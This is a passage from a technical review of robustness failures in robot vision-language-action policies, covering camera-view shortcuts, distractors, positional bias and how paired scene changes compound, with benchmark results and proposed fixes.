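Success fell considerably with the halfway view, which was new to the policy. It fell further with the swapped views, at 10° and 70°, even though these were at the edges of ranges used in training. A link between view and task can explain this result, but unfamiliar views cannot. The remaining 27% of the swapped episodes failed in other ways.

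Kim and colleagues designed a training method called DILL to weaken this link. It first trains an encoder to produce the same features when the camera view, background or lighting of a recording changes. The policy then predicts these features for the next few moments of the task and uses the prediction to choose its movements. With the views swapped, success rose to 58% and the shortcut rate fell to 5%. When the policy instead predicted features from an ordinary video encoder, which still contained information about the camera view, success stayed at zero and the shortcut rate at 65%.

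They also tested a real arm on pointing at a cup and placing a die. In training, instructions for red targets always came with the left camera view and those for blue targets with the right. After they swapped the views, the ordinary policy chose the wrong target in 47.2% of trials and succeeded in 29.7%.

This is weaker evidence than the simulation. If the other 23.1% were all failed attempts at the right target, the policy would have chosen the right target slightly more than half the time, about as often as by chance. A success rate for the familiar combinations would show whether it could tell the targets apart. DILL's result is clearer, with 80.2% success and no wrong-target trials.

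### How the cue reaches the movement

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for the cue inside the policies. Let h be the features from which the policy computes its movement in a crossed scene. Let c_task be the average features for the familiar combination with the same task, and c_cue the average for the familiar combination with the same cue. They define the action margin as

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

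The margin is −1 if the features match those of the instructed task and +1 if they match those of the cue's task. It can be computed from the first image of each recording, without running the robot. Across 21 combinations of policy and view difference, a higher margin usually went with a higher shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83).

The researchers then blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer of the network at a time. In the early layers, the image shifted the features towards the cue's task. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted them back in later layers. In policies that took the shortcut more often, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

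If that account is right, training a policy to rely more on the instruction should reduce shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, while training adjusts those features to make the prediction fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes the more stable guide to the task. With swapped views, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. The method was less reliable for π0.5, which still took the shortcut about 90% of the time in one of three training runs.

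After training, new classifiers could still identify the task from π0's image features, so the cue remained in the network even though π0 no longer acted on it. DILL seems to remove more of this information. Simple classifiers given the features that determine the movement identified the view, lighting or image noise 64.4% of the time for the ordinary policy and 25.4% of the time for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing.

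Measuring how much attention a policy pays to the instruction cannot replace a crossed test. Gerigk and colleagues directly penalised attention to the image, which made the instruction dominate their measure of influence on the policy's features, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes.

### Which object does the policy mistake, and when?

A cue can also mislead a policy at just one stage of a task. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT, which predicts short sequences of movements, to pick up an object and put it in a receptacle. It learned from 100 scripted demonstrations per task in tidy simulated scenes. The object's position varied in both tasks, but the receptacle moved only in Task 2. In tidy scenes, ACT succeeded 98.5% of the time on Task 1 and 99.7% on Task 2.

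The researchers then added rival objects and receptacles that had the target's colour, its shape or neither. They recorded separately whether ACT picked the target, lifted it after picking it, and placed it correctly after lifting it. For Task 2, they report these results:

| Rivals added | Picked the target | Lifted it, if picked | Placed it, if lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
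| Two receptacles of the target's shape | 97.5% | – | 33.9% |

The rates for the separate stages show that ACT still lifted and placed the object well once it had chosen the right one. Multiplying the rates in the first row gives an overall success rate of about 35%, which on its own could suggest that the rival objects had disrupted every movement.

The placement result is close to chance. With two rivals and the real receptacle in view, a policy that recognised receptacles only by shape would choose correctly 33.3% of the time. With three rival objects, a policy that chose only by colour would be correct 25% of the time. ACT did somewhat better than 25%, so it probably also used other information.

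Colour therefore misled ACT most when it picked up the object, and shape misled it most when it put the object down. Chavan and colleagues caution that this pattern may be specific to the objects they used. For example, a bigger difference in colour between the objects would have made colour a more useful cue for picking. Testing this would require balancing the colours and shapes across objects and receptacles.

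The stage results also don't show what ACT did when it failed to pick the target. It may have grasped a rival, or it may have reached between two objects and closed on nothing. A separate test with cups gives direct evidence, but for a modified version of ACT that receives a small picture of the object it should handle, without the object's location. When the researchers replaced that picture with one of a rival cup, the policy chose the rival in 35% to 91% of attempts, compared with 0% to 1% before. Changing the information about appearance was therefore enough to redirect a working movement to a different object.

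With one rival of every type present, standard ACT's success rate fell to 39.5% on Task 1 and 14.0% on Task 2. Pasting artificial rivals into the training images raised these rates to 100% and 64%. The modified policy, which also trained on such images and learned to direct part of its attention to whichever item mattered at that stage, reached 94.5% and 88.5%.

A policy can become insensitive to distractors and still lack the information it needs for the task. The policy trained on pasted images alone was the least affected internally by the pasted rivals, but it retained less information about where the receptacle was than the modified policy did. It placed objects correctly only 66.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the modified policy.

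On a real UR3e arm, standard ACT succeeded in 17 and 16 of 20 trials on the two tasks in tidy scenes, but in none of the 40 trials with mixed rivals. The modified version succeeded in 13 and 12 of 20 trials with rivals. The real trials did not separate the stages, so they cannot confirm that the arm failed in the same way as in simulation.

Chavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test of π0.5 with medical instruments, where the correct destination depended on a visible mark representing contamination. They trained one version of the policy on images with the destination highlighted. Without the highlight, this version completed all 15 attempts at the other steps but chose the correct destination in only 5 of 10 attempts. With the highlight, it chose correctly every time. The 5 correct choices could again come from guessing between two places, and ten attempts are too few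 to conclude more.

The competing objects in these tests were new to the policy, but an object that was present throughout training can also become a cue, like the toaster that always stood beside the can. *Causal-ACT* (2025), which Chavan and colleagues cite, showed that ACT can use distractors as cues when they coincided with particular actions in training. A crossed test would move the toaster to the other end of the counter and record whether the arm followed it.

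### When a small drop is the warning sign

A policy should succeed about as often with a new tablecloth, because the task is still the same. But when several objects are within reach, removing the instruction should make the policy fail more often. If its success rate barely changes, it must be choosing the object in some other way.

Fei and colleagues ran this test by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, after noticing that reworded instructions did it little harm. Its success rate was largely unchanged on a set of tasks that involve putting a particular grocery item in a basket, and fell substantially only on a set of longer tasks. The policy presumably recognised each grocery scene and repeated the task paired with it in training.

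The blank-instruction result could also mean that the policy follows instructions when it has them and relies on the scene when it doesn't. Fei and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and changed the target named in the instruction, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot carried out the original task, such as picking up the soup when told to pick up the butter.

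This is a crossed test because the familiar scene points to one object and the instruction to another. However, Fei and colleagues do not report a shortcut rate, so it is unclear how many failures were competent attempts at the old target.

Language scores on LIBERO-Plus are therefore hard to interpret on their own. DILL succeeded only 2.9% of the time with reworded instructions, while OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded 70.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute DILL's score to poor generalization to new wording. But rewording can hurt a policy only if it uses the instruction, so OpenVLA-OFT's higher score could reflect either better language understanding or less use of language. Changing the target in the instruction would distinguish these explanations.

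### Does such a policy have a goal?

The word "goal" may be too strong for a network that turns images into small movements. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that some policies may blend "visually indexed motor programs", stored movements that particular images trigger. Such a policy could carry out the wrong task smoothly without representing any outcome.

The simulated test by Xing and colleagues fits this description. They removed the second bowl from the LIBERO scenes, so a robot that took the shortcut must have reached for a place with no bowl, which is hard to describe as aiming for the wrong bowl.

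Goal misgeneralization is defined only by behaviour, not by desires or plans. Distinguishing it from an ordinary failure still matters in practice. Someone will probably notice if a robot drops a contaminated instrument, but they may not if it places the instrument neatly among the clean ones.

Moving an object can test whether a policy is following the object or its position. Suppose a robot told to pick up the tomato sauce picks up the soup instead. If researchers then move the soup and the arm follows it, the behaviour is directed at the soup. If the gripper closes on the empty spot where the soup used to be, the policy shows positional bias.

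## Do policies look for the object or go to where it used to be?

Policies trained on demonstrations in which the target hardly moves mostly go to where it used to be, especially when another object now stands there. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) provides the sharpest test, moving the target nearby and putting a different object in its old place. On a real arm, the combined success of two policies fell from 36 of 40 ordinary trials to one of 40 with this change. Positional bias is probably not the whole explanation, though. One policy failed more often in rearranged scenes even when given the target's correct location, and some policies can still reach an object that has moved only a short way.

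### Adding objects and moving the target

LIBERO-Plus's layout factor combines two changes, adding objects and moving the target, but Fei and colleagues also scored them separately. Adding objects barely lowered the success of five policies (π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA, WorldVLA and RIPT-VLA), but moving the target lowered it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where the target usually was instead of learning to recognise it.

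That conclusion fits the results, since clutter elsewhere on the table would not disturb a policy that always goes to the same place. But success rates alone cannot distinguish such a policy from one that reached for the displaced object and failed to grasp it. The drop that Morgan and colleagues measured in *Colosseum V2* when they randomized the objects' starting poses is ambiguous in the same way.

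The training data gives good reason to expect positional bias. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations of each task, and Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that almost all of them share one layout. A policy that goes to the usual place therefore fits the demonstrations as well as one that looks for the target.

### Swapped, replaced and missing targets

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-PRO* because the standard LIBERO test scenes differ so little from the training scenes. Their benchmark changes the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. They ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task.

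The benchmark's public leaderboard now includes more policies. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reprint its scores in *Grounded Action Model* for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. These are the averages over the four groups:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look or size of objects | 93% | 91% | 79% | 96% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 97% | 96% |
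| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 1% | 21% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 7% | 1% |

The leaderboard's position test swaps pairs of objects, according to Singh and Kanjilal. A policy that goes to the target's old place therefore finds another object there to pick up.

The task scores are less reliable because they depend on which instruction the policy received. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent test that, like their own tests, took the instruction from the altered task file. In that test, π0.5 averaged 26% on the changed tasks, not 1%.

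They also criticise the benchmark's overall average. Changing an object's look or rewording the instruction doesn't change the layout or the task, so a policy can pass these tests by repeating its training movements. A policy that passed all of these tests and failed all the others would average 50% over the four changes in the table, compared with 48% for OpenVLA.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a task in which the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

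The policy started reaching even when the bottle was missing, so it did not need to see the target to begin. This is weaker evidence about how the policy would choose between two places, because the scene had no correct place to reach. These are also single examples, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often each behaviour occurred.

Zhou and colleagues next moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once it had moved more than 0.2 units (presumably metres), and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. Their inference that the policies do not locate the object at all while they work is too strong. A policy that exactly repeated its training movement would fail after a shift of a few centimetres at most, because the gripper opens little wider than the objects it grasps. If these policies succeeded at all after the target had moved 10 or 20 cm, they must have adjusted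 their movements to some extent.

### Another object in the target's place

*LIBERO-VPro* compares several kinds of distractor, including one placed in the target's usual position. It tests three VLAs and three world-action models (FastWAM, LingBot-VA and LaWAM), which are policies that also learn to predict how the scene will change. The study covers about 196,000 simulated episodes. Each result below comes from 40 tasks with ten trials each, for five of the six policies.

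| Added object | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | LaWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Same category as the target | 80.0% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Same colour | 92.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Same shape | 88.5% | 91.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| In the arm's usual path | 31.8% | 36.0% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 34.8% |
| In the target's usual place | 4.3% | 22.3% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 14.5% |

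Adding an object that resembled the target had little effect on performance as long as the target stayed in its usual place, but every policy performed very poorly when another object took that place. In that second test, a policy that goes to the familiar place reaches a different object from the one named in the instruction.

The researchers also recorded what the gripper touched. The gripper touched only the distractor much more often when the distractor was in the target's usual place than when it merely shared the target's colour or shape. These contacts are better evidence of positional bias than the success rates because they show that the arm often went to the target's usual place.

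The test still changes two things at once, because it moves the target and puts another object in its old place. Moving the target by the same amount but leaving its old place empty would show how much of the effect comes from the replacement object.

In another test, the researchers hid the target in the camera images but left it in its usual place. The six policies still succeeded 81% to 93% of the time, averaged over different amounts and timings of masking. Hiding the gripper or the points of contact reduced most policies' success far more, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 16% of the time. Policies apparently need to see what the gripper is doing more than they need to see the target. However, the patch covering the target also marked its location, so the policies may have reached for the patch.

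The real-robot trials used a Franka Research 3 arm, two policies and two tasks. The researchers ran ten trials of each policy on each task in five conditions, or 200 trials in all. These are the results for the ordinary scene and the same-position distractor:

| Policy and task | Ordinary scene | Target moved, distractor in its place |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, pick up and place | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| π0.5, move an object across the table | 10/10 | 0/10 |
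| LaWAM, pick up and place | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| LaWAM, move an object across the table | 8/10 | 0/10 |

The fall from 36 successes to one is too large to be due to chance. But the contact records come only from the simulator, so it is unknown how often the arm reached for the distractor in the real trials.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which a robot has to put a named fruit on a plate. After the researchers swapped the target with another object, the policy grasped the target in only 3 of 18 episodes. The paper describes the other 15 as reaches to the old location, but some may have been failed grasps of the target, because its progress measure cannot distinguish those from reaches for the wrong object.

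### Can the policy find the object but not reach it?

A policy could also recognise the object in its new place and still fail because it has not learned the movement needed to reach it.

*LIBERO-VPro* gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers changed an object's pose, for example by turning a bowl upside down, success fell to between 25% and 30%. When they left the object alone and only made its pose look ambiguous in the images, success stayed between 69% and 94%. The policies had trouble when a task required different actions, but they may also have failed to detect that it did.

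Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their policy, w²VLA, takes separate inputs for the locations of the relevant objects and the skill to perform. The location input is a heatmap on a 16-by-16 grid over the camera image. Normally a pretrained vision-language model makes this map from the object's name, but the model could not locate LIBERO's crudely drawn groceries. In an audit of 3,775 steps, the map's brightest cell never fell on the target.

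Tsagkas and colleagues therefore replaced the model with an oracle, a component that reads the true outlines of the target and its destination from the simulator. With the oracle, w²VLA succeeded 88.6% of the time in unchanged scenes and 67.3% of the time with LIBERO-Plus's layout changes. The oracle still marked displaced targets correctly, so they attribute the drop to the part of the policy that produces movements, which they say could not adapt its trajectories to unfamiliar placements.

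This conclusion may be partly right, but the experiment does not establish it, because the layout changes include added objects and the results for displaced targets are not reported separately. In the team's real-robot tests, clutter alone lowered w²VLA's score by 14 to 17 points when three to five distractors were present. The arm usually chose the right object but handled it imprecisely. Clutter could also explain much of the 21-point drop in simulation.

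Giving a policy the correct location also does not guarantee that the policy uses it. During training, the heatmap for a given task hardly changed between demonstrations, so the policy could have treated the heatmap as a task label and linked each label to a stored movement.

Other real-robot trials by Tsagkas and colleagues show that π0.5 does not always go to a fixed place. They trained it on two objects, each paired with its own skill, and varied the objects' positions across the 16 demonstrations of each pair. When they swapped the skills in the instructions, π0.5 generally chose the correct object but usually performed the movement paired with that object in training, such as moving a banana back when told to rotate it. With varied positions, the policy had learned to find the object, but its shortcut was to choose the movement based on the object rather than the instruction.

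### Giving the policy the object's position

If positional bias causes many of the failures, a policy should do better when its input includes the target's position. The Grounded Action Model (GAM) of Zhang and colleagues uses a pretrained detector to estimate the 3D position, size and orientation of each object named in the instruction, and passes these estimates to the network that moves the arm. That network was trained on LIBERO's original demonstrations, which contain only the usual layouts.

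Singh and Kanjilal's policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of objects and positions, but it trained on new layouts as well. They placed the objects and fixtures at random and generated a demonstration to match each layout. For each part of a human demonstration, let E be the pose of the gripper, O the original pose of the object it is acting on, and O′ the object's new pose, all written as transformation matrices. The new gripper pose is

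E′ = O′ O⁻¹ E.

This keeps the gripper's movement relative to the object the same. If a can moves 20 cm to the left, the whole grasp moves 20 cm to the left, and if the can turns, the grasp turns too. The team replayed every generated demonstration in the simulator and kept those that completed the task, which left 132,610 for training.

The table shows success on LIBERO-PRO's position test:

| Group of tasks | π0.5 | GAM | RageVLA |
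|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (choose a bowl by its location) | 20% | 60% | 53% |
| Object (put a grocery item in a basket) | 17% | 47% | 94% |
| Goal (different actions in one scene) | 38% | 19% | 38% or less |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 8% | 5% | 51% |

GAM's gains on the Spatial and Object tasks suggest that movements like those in the original demonstrations could reach many displaced targets, but nothing had directed those movements to the new positions. On the Goal tasks and the longer tasks, however, having the target's position did not help.

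GAM also hides most of the scene, keeping only the image regions that show the relevant objects and the arm. This alone could reduce positional bias, because the policy can no longer use a familiar scene as a cue to repeat the movement that went with it. On another simulated benchmark, restoring the full image and the full point cloud lowered GAM's average success from 46.8% to 10.3%. The LIBERO-PRO results do not show how much of the gain came from the added positions and how much from hiding the background.

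RageVLA scores much higher than GAM on the Object tasks and the longer tasks, as one would expect if varied movements matter too. It has no such lead on the Spatial tasks. Singh and Kanjilal moved objects only slightly in tasks whose instructions mention a location, because moving them further could make an instruction such as "the bowl next to the plate" false. GAM and RageVLA differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the extra layouts contributed.

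Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether RageVLA uses the positions it receives by shuffling the positions in its object list while leaving the camera images unchanged. Success on the Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, over 200 episodes per condition. The arm therefore depended on the listed positions even in LIBERO's usual layouts, where a memorised movement would have worked. When they instead moved the real target by 28 cm, RageVLA still succeeded 86.5% of the time.

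These two policies are new designs, so they are not evidence of what an existing policy could already do. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests this by steering an existing policy without retraining it. On LIBERO-PRO's Object tasks with changed positions, steering raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the policy must already have been capable of many of the movements it had failed to make. The steered policy still failed in most episodes, so the other explanation remains possible.

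### What the gripper's path can show

Researchers could tell positional bias from an inability to produce the movement by checking where the gripper goes, whether it corrects its course, and how its error grows as the target moves further from its original position.

Let p₀ be the target's usual position, p₁ its new position and q the place where the gripper first closes. The share of the displacement that the arm followed is

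s = (q − p₀) · (p₁ − p₀) / ‖p₁ − p₀‖².

The value of s is 0 if the gripper closes at the object's old place and 1 if it closes at the new one. Suppose a can moves 30 cm to the left and two policies both fail the task. A policy with complete positional bias closes its gripper 30 cm from the can, so s is 0. A policy that has located the can but grasps clumsily might close 3 cm short of it, so s is 0.9.

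The cause of the miss should also affect how the miss grows as the can moves farther from its original position. With complete positional bias, the miss equals the displacement. If the policy aims correctly but wasn't trained enough on the motions needed to reach the can, the miss should stay small near the demonstrated positions and grow once the arm has to move in unfamiliar ways. A policy that always shifts its reach by half the displacement would miss by the other half, which would suggest that it aims between the old and new positions.

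Real policies seem to combine a memorised reach with a late correction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0 and π0-FAST reached some objects that had moved a short way but almost none that had moved more than 30 cm. The paper suggests that the instruction first sends the arm towards a familiar place, and that camera images then guide small adjustments near the object. The networks that produce the movements attended less to the object when the gripper was further from it, which fits this account.

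A late correction would explain why OpenVLA and π0 tolerate some displacement in LIBERO-PRO but fail completely when the object moves farther. It could also explain why a distractor in the target's old place is so harmful. The arm would go to the familiar place, and the correction would then guide the gripper to the distractor because it is graspable and in view.

π0.5 can appear either robust or heavily biased, depending on the type of displacement. In the results that Tsagkas and colleagues reprint, it succeeded 86.0% of the time with LIBERO-Plus's layout changes, compared with 96.9% in the usual scenes. It averaged 21% when LIBERO-PRO swapped objects and 22.3% when *LIBERO-VPro* filled the target's old place. Some of LIBERO-Plus's layout changes only add objects, and its displaced targets do not trade places with anything.

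Distance from the robot affected success in *RoboLab* and can also confound the comparison, because moving the target far may put it where the arm can hardly work. Researchers could avoid this by moving the target to a place where the policy already picks up a different object in another task. Because the policy can already reach that place, a gripper that still closed at the old one would be strong evidence of positional bias.

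## Are two changes worse than one?

Two scene changes together did hardly more harm than the worse of the two alone in some tests, but much more in others. Xie and colleagues found little added harm for most pairs of factors and concluded that researchers can study the factors separately. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did worse with every pair of changes than one would expect from its results with each change alone. The two studies measure interactions differently, but their results conflict under either measure.

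### The two sets of results

Xie and colleagues tested their robot with new table textures, alone and combined with either new distractors or new backgrounds. The robot succeeded in 19 of 36 trials (52.8%) with a new table texture alone, 18 of 36 (50.0%) when the distractors were also new, and 20 of 36 (55.6%) when the background was also new.

Tests in the Factor World simulator covered all 21 pairs of seven factors. For 16 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder factor alone. Two of the other five pairs were easier than their harder factor alone: new distractors with new object textures, and new distractors with new lighting.

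Fei and colleagues tested six factors singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out reworded instructions because OpenVLA-OFT partly ignores its instructions. The policy succeeded 85.8% of the time with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera, but only 37.7% with both.

### What counts as an interaction?

Xie and colleagues compare each pair with its harder factor. If P_A and P_B are the success rates after each change alone and P_AB is the rate after both, their measure is

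(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B).

A value of zero means that the milder change added no harm, and a negative value means that it added some.

Fei and colleagues instead use a covariance among successful trials. Suppose researchers run equally many trials with neither change, with only A, with only B, and with both, and call the success rates s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁. Let S be the sum of the four rates. Of all the successes, a share s₁₁/S came from trials with both changes, (s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S from trials with A, and (s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S from trials with B. The covariance is the first share minus the product of the other two:

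Δ = s₁₁/S − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S².

Putting both terms over S² and multiplying out cancels everything except two products:

Δ = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S².

The covariance is therefore negative exactly when s₁₁s₀₀ < s₁₀s₀₁. Dividing both sides by s₀₀² gives

s₁₁/s₀₀ < (s₁₀/s₀₀)(s₀₁/s₀₀).

Each fraction is the share of its original successes that the policy keeps. If it keeps 80% under change A and 50% under change B, the covariance is zero when it keeps 40% under both. So Fei and colleagues count an interaction only when the policy keeps less under both changes than the product of the two separate fractions.

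The two measures can disagree about the same data. For example, a policy might succeed 90% of the time in its usual scene, 60% with a new tablecloth, 70% with a new lamp and 50% with both. Success with both changes is 17% lower, in relative terms, than with the tablecloth alone, so by the first measure the changes compound. But multiplying the two separate effects gives an expected success rate of 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.9, or about 47%, and the policy did slightly better than that, with a covariance of +0.004.

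If the losses from two changes multiply exactly, Xie and colleagues' measure equals the negative of the relative drop in success from the milder change. A pair whose milder change reduces successes by less than 6% would then fall inside their 6% band, even though the losses multiply. This could account for some of the 16 pairs in Factor World. With 100 training environments, every single-factor gap in Factor World was below 10 percentage points, so many of the milder changes may have had very little effect.

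### Does the choice of measure explain the disagreement?

If the effects of the two changes multiplied, the robot would succeed about 46% of the time with a new table texture and new distractors, and about 51% of the time with a new table texture and a new background. The measured rates were slightly higher, at 50.0% and 55.6%, so by Fei and colleagues' measure, the changes don't compound in the robot results either.

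LIBERO-Plus also shows compounding by Xie and colleagues' measure. For all 15 pairs of changes, the success rate is 18% to 51% lower than with the harder change alone. The table shows six of these pairs. The predictions use OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1% success rate in unchanged scenes.

| Pair of changes | Each alone | Predicted by multiplication | Both together | Compared with harder factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
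| Background and camera | 85.8%, 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% | −34% |
| Background and sensor noise | 85.8%, 71.5% | 63.1% | 51.1% | −29% |
| Starting pose and sensor noise | 39.1%, 71.5% | 28.8% | 22.2% | −43% |
| Camera and starting pose | 57.3%, 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% | −51% |
| Layout and background | 71.8%, 85.8% | 63.4% | 57.0% | −21% |
| Layout and lighting | 71.8%, 82.1% | 60.7% | 57.2% | −20% |

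For all 15 pairs, the measured rate is 3 to 13 percentage points below the prediction. An error in the unperturbed rate can't explain this, because every pair would still be below its prediction if that rate were 100%.

Which pair of changes looks worst depends on the measure. Moving the camera and changing the starting pose together lowers success furthest below the rate for the harder change alone, but multiplying the separate effects of these two severe changes predicts most of that drop. The largest loss beyond what multiplication predicts, 13 points, comes from moving the camera and changing the background. Changing the background alone did the least damage of the six changes, so someone who had seen only the single-change results might have left it out of further tests.

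Fei and colleagues checked their results with a chi-squared test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a deviation at least this large. That probability was below 5% for 12 of the 15 pairs. The other three all included new lighting. The test is rather conservative because it uses only the success counts. If we include the failures and treat the trials as independent, those three pairs also fall below 5%.

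### Could the robot trials have missed an interaction?

The robot results are too uncertain to rule out an interaction as large as those in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus pair most like the robot's table-and-distractor test is probably layout and background, whose joint success rate was 10% lower than multiplication predicts. With the same shortfall, the robot would have succeeded in about 15 of 36 trials instead of the 18 that Xie and colleagues observed, and chance could easily account for that difference.

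The simulated results are harder to dismiss because each pair had at least 1,500 attempts, assuming Xie and colleagues tested pairs the same way as single factors.

But the simulated results average over three tasks, which can hide compounding. Suppose a policy always succeeds on two tasks in the usual scene. Under either of two changes alone, it succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 30% on the other. It averages 60% under each change, so multiplying the averages predicts 36% under both. But if the success rates multiply within each task, the policy succeeds 81% of the time on the first and 9% on the second, an average of 45%. The two changes together look less harmful than predicted only because the same task is fragile under both.

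The tasks in LIBERO-Plus seem to differ in this way. On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 88.3% of the time with a moved camera and 96.3% with sensor noise, compared with 38.9% and 72.3% on the Object tasks. Such differences should raise the joint success rate above the prediction, but the measured rate with both changes was 36.7%, about 5 points below the prediction. The two changes may therefore interact more strongly within a typical task than the average suggests. Averaging could also have hidden a weaker interaction in Xie and colleagues' results.

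### Did varied training protect the policies?

Xie and colleagues chose the pairs of changes they tested on the robot from the factors that varied most in training, so the robot had a good chance of handling them. They did not pair a new camera angle with any other change, although an interaction is more likely there because the camera stayed fixed in training.

In Factor World, all the factors varied together during training, so the policy was trained on simultaneous changes in texture, lighting and camera position. OpenVLA-OFT learned LIBERO's tasks from demonstrations with little of this variation. Its earlier training on varied robot recordings from many laboratories evidently did not make it robust to the combined changes.

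A policy can fail completely on a new pairing of object and location even when it has seen each of them in other pairings. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained SmolVLA to pick objects from five regions of the workspace, but showed it each object in only three of them. The policy succeeded 44% of the time on familiar pairings and never on held-out ones. The arm always reached the instructed object on familiar pairings, but did not do so reliably on held-out ones.

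This result supports the idea that training on each value separately is not enough. But it concerns new combinations of familiar values, whereas Xie and colleagues and Fei and colleagues combined unfamiliar ones. Positional bias could also cause the failure, even if the policy has no general difficulty with two changes. A direct test of the effect of varied training would train one version of a policy on combined changes and another on single changes, then test both on the same pairs of changes.

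### When small errors add up

Whether two changes compound could also depend on the size of each. The drinks can described earlier leaves the gripper 6.5 mm to spare on each side. Suppose a moved camera shifts the arm's aim by 4 mm and a blurred image shifts it by another 4 mm in the same direction. The gripper can tolerate either error alone, but the combined 8 mm error makes it miss. Multiplying the separate effects would predict no loss, because neither change causes a failure by itself.

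If each change instead shifted the aim by 10 mm, either one would ruin the grasp, and adding the other would not change the success rate. Two sufficiently small changes would do no harm even together. Interactions should therefore be strongest when each change uses up much of the policy's margin for error without exceeding it.

The camera moved much further in LIBERO-Plus than in Factor World's main comparison, which may have left OpenVLA-OFT less margin for a second error.

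Fei and colleagues give examples of failures that fit this account, in which moved cameras, shadows, blurred images and added objects each led a policy to misjudge the target's position. These are selected examples of single changes, so they don't show two such errors adding together. Fei and colleagues attribute the interactions to entangled representations, meaning that the network does not keep the effects of different changes separate. Their experiment with pairs of changes recorded only success rates, which cannot distinguish this explanation from errors that add up in the arm's aim.

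The type of policy might also matter, since OpenVLA-OFT is far larger than either policy Xie and colleagues used. But the studies also differed in their training data and scene changes, so it is not yet clear how much of the disagreement comes from the policy.

### Everything at once

When THE COLOSSEUM applied all of its changes together, the success rate of every model trained on its demonstrations fell by at least three quarters. PerAct's fell from 34.5% to 6.4%, which Pumacay and colleagues take as a sign of "some degree of compounding effect".

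PerAct did worse in the combined test than under its hardest single change, new table textures, which had left it at 23.2% success. The combined result is 72% lower than that on Xie and colleagues' measure. But a large loss is expected when many factors change, even if their effects simply multiply. Multiplying the shares of success that PerAct kept under new distractors, target colours, table colours, lighting, table textures, wall textures and camera poses gives a predicted success rate of about 10%. The combined test also changed other properties, such as object size and texture, which could lower the prediction further.

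This prediction is very sensitive to the unperturbed success rate, because combining seven factors means dividing by that rate six times. If PerAct's true unperturbed rate were 36.5% instead of 34.5%, the prediction would drop to about 7%. The all-factors result is therefore not good evidence that the factors interact beyond multiplying.

Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the changes make the tasks themselves harder, so some of the loss may not be a failure to generalize. They trained another version of PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all the changes present. It succeeded 27.5% of the time in the combined test, still 7 percentage points below the original version's rate in unchanged scenes.

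*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al.) keeps a condition that applies every change at once, but it does not test changes in pairs. A low score in that condition means that a policy cannot handle all the changes together, but it does not show which changes interact.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on three harmful combinations across 270 simulated scenes. It groups changes by whether they affect the images, the spatial arrangement, or the arm's starting state or movements. A combination can include several factors from each group. In about half the trials, some settings could also change during the task.

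The policies kept an average of 16.5% of their usual success under a combination of changes from one group, but only 2.9% under a combination from all three. This shows how little current VLAs can do under several severe changes, but it is not a neutral test of whether the changes interact. Xiao and colleagues first looked for the most harmful settings of each factor, then used two reference policies to choose combinations that lowered success as much as possible without reducing it to zero for both policies.

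The single changes were tested on only those two policies in 18 scenes, so the full set has no matching single-factor results. The fall from 16.5% to 2.9% could therefore reflect a true interaction between changes, separate losses multiplying together, or the inclusion of more harmful changes.

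## How far can a ranking of factors be trusted?

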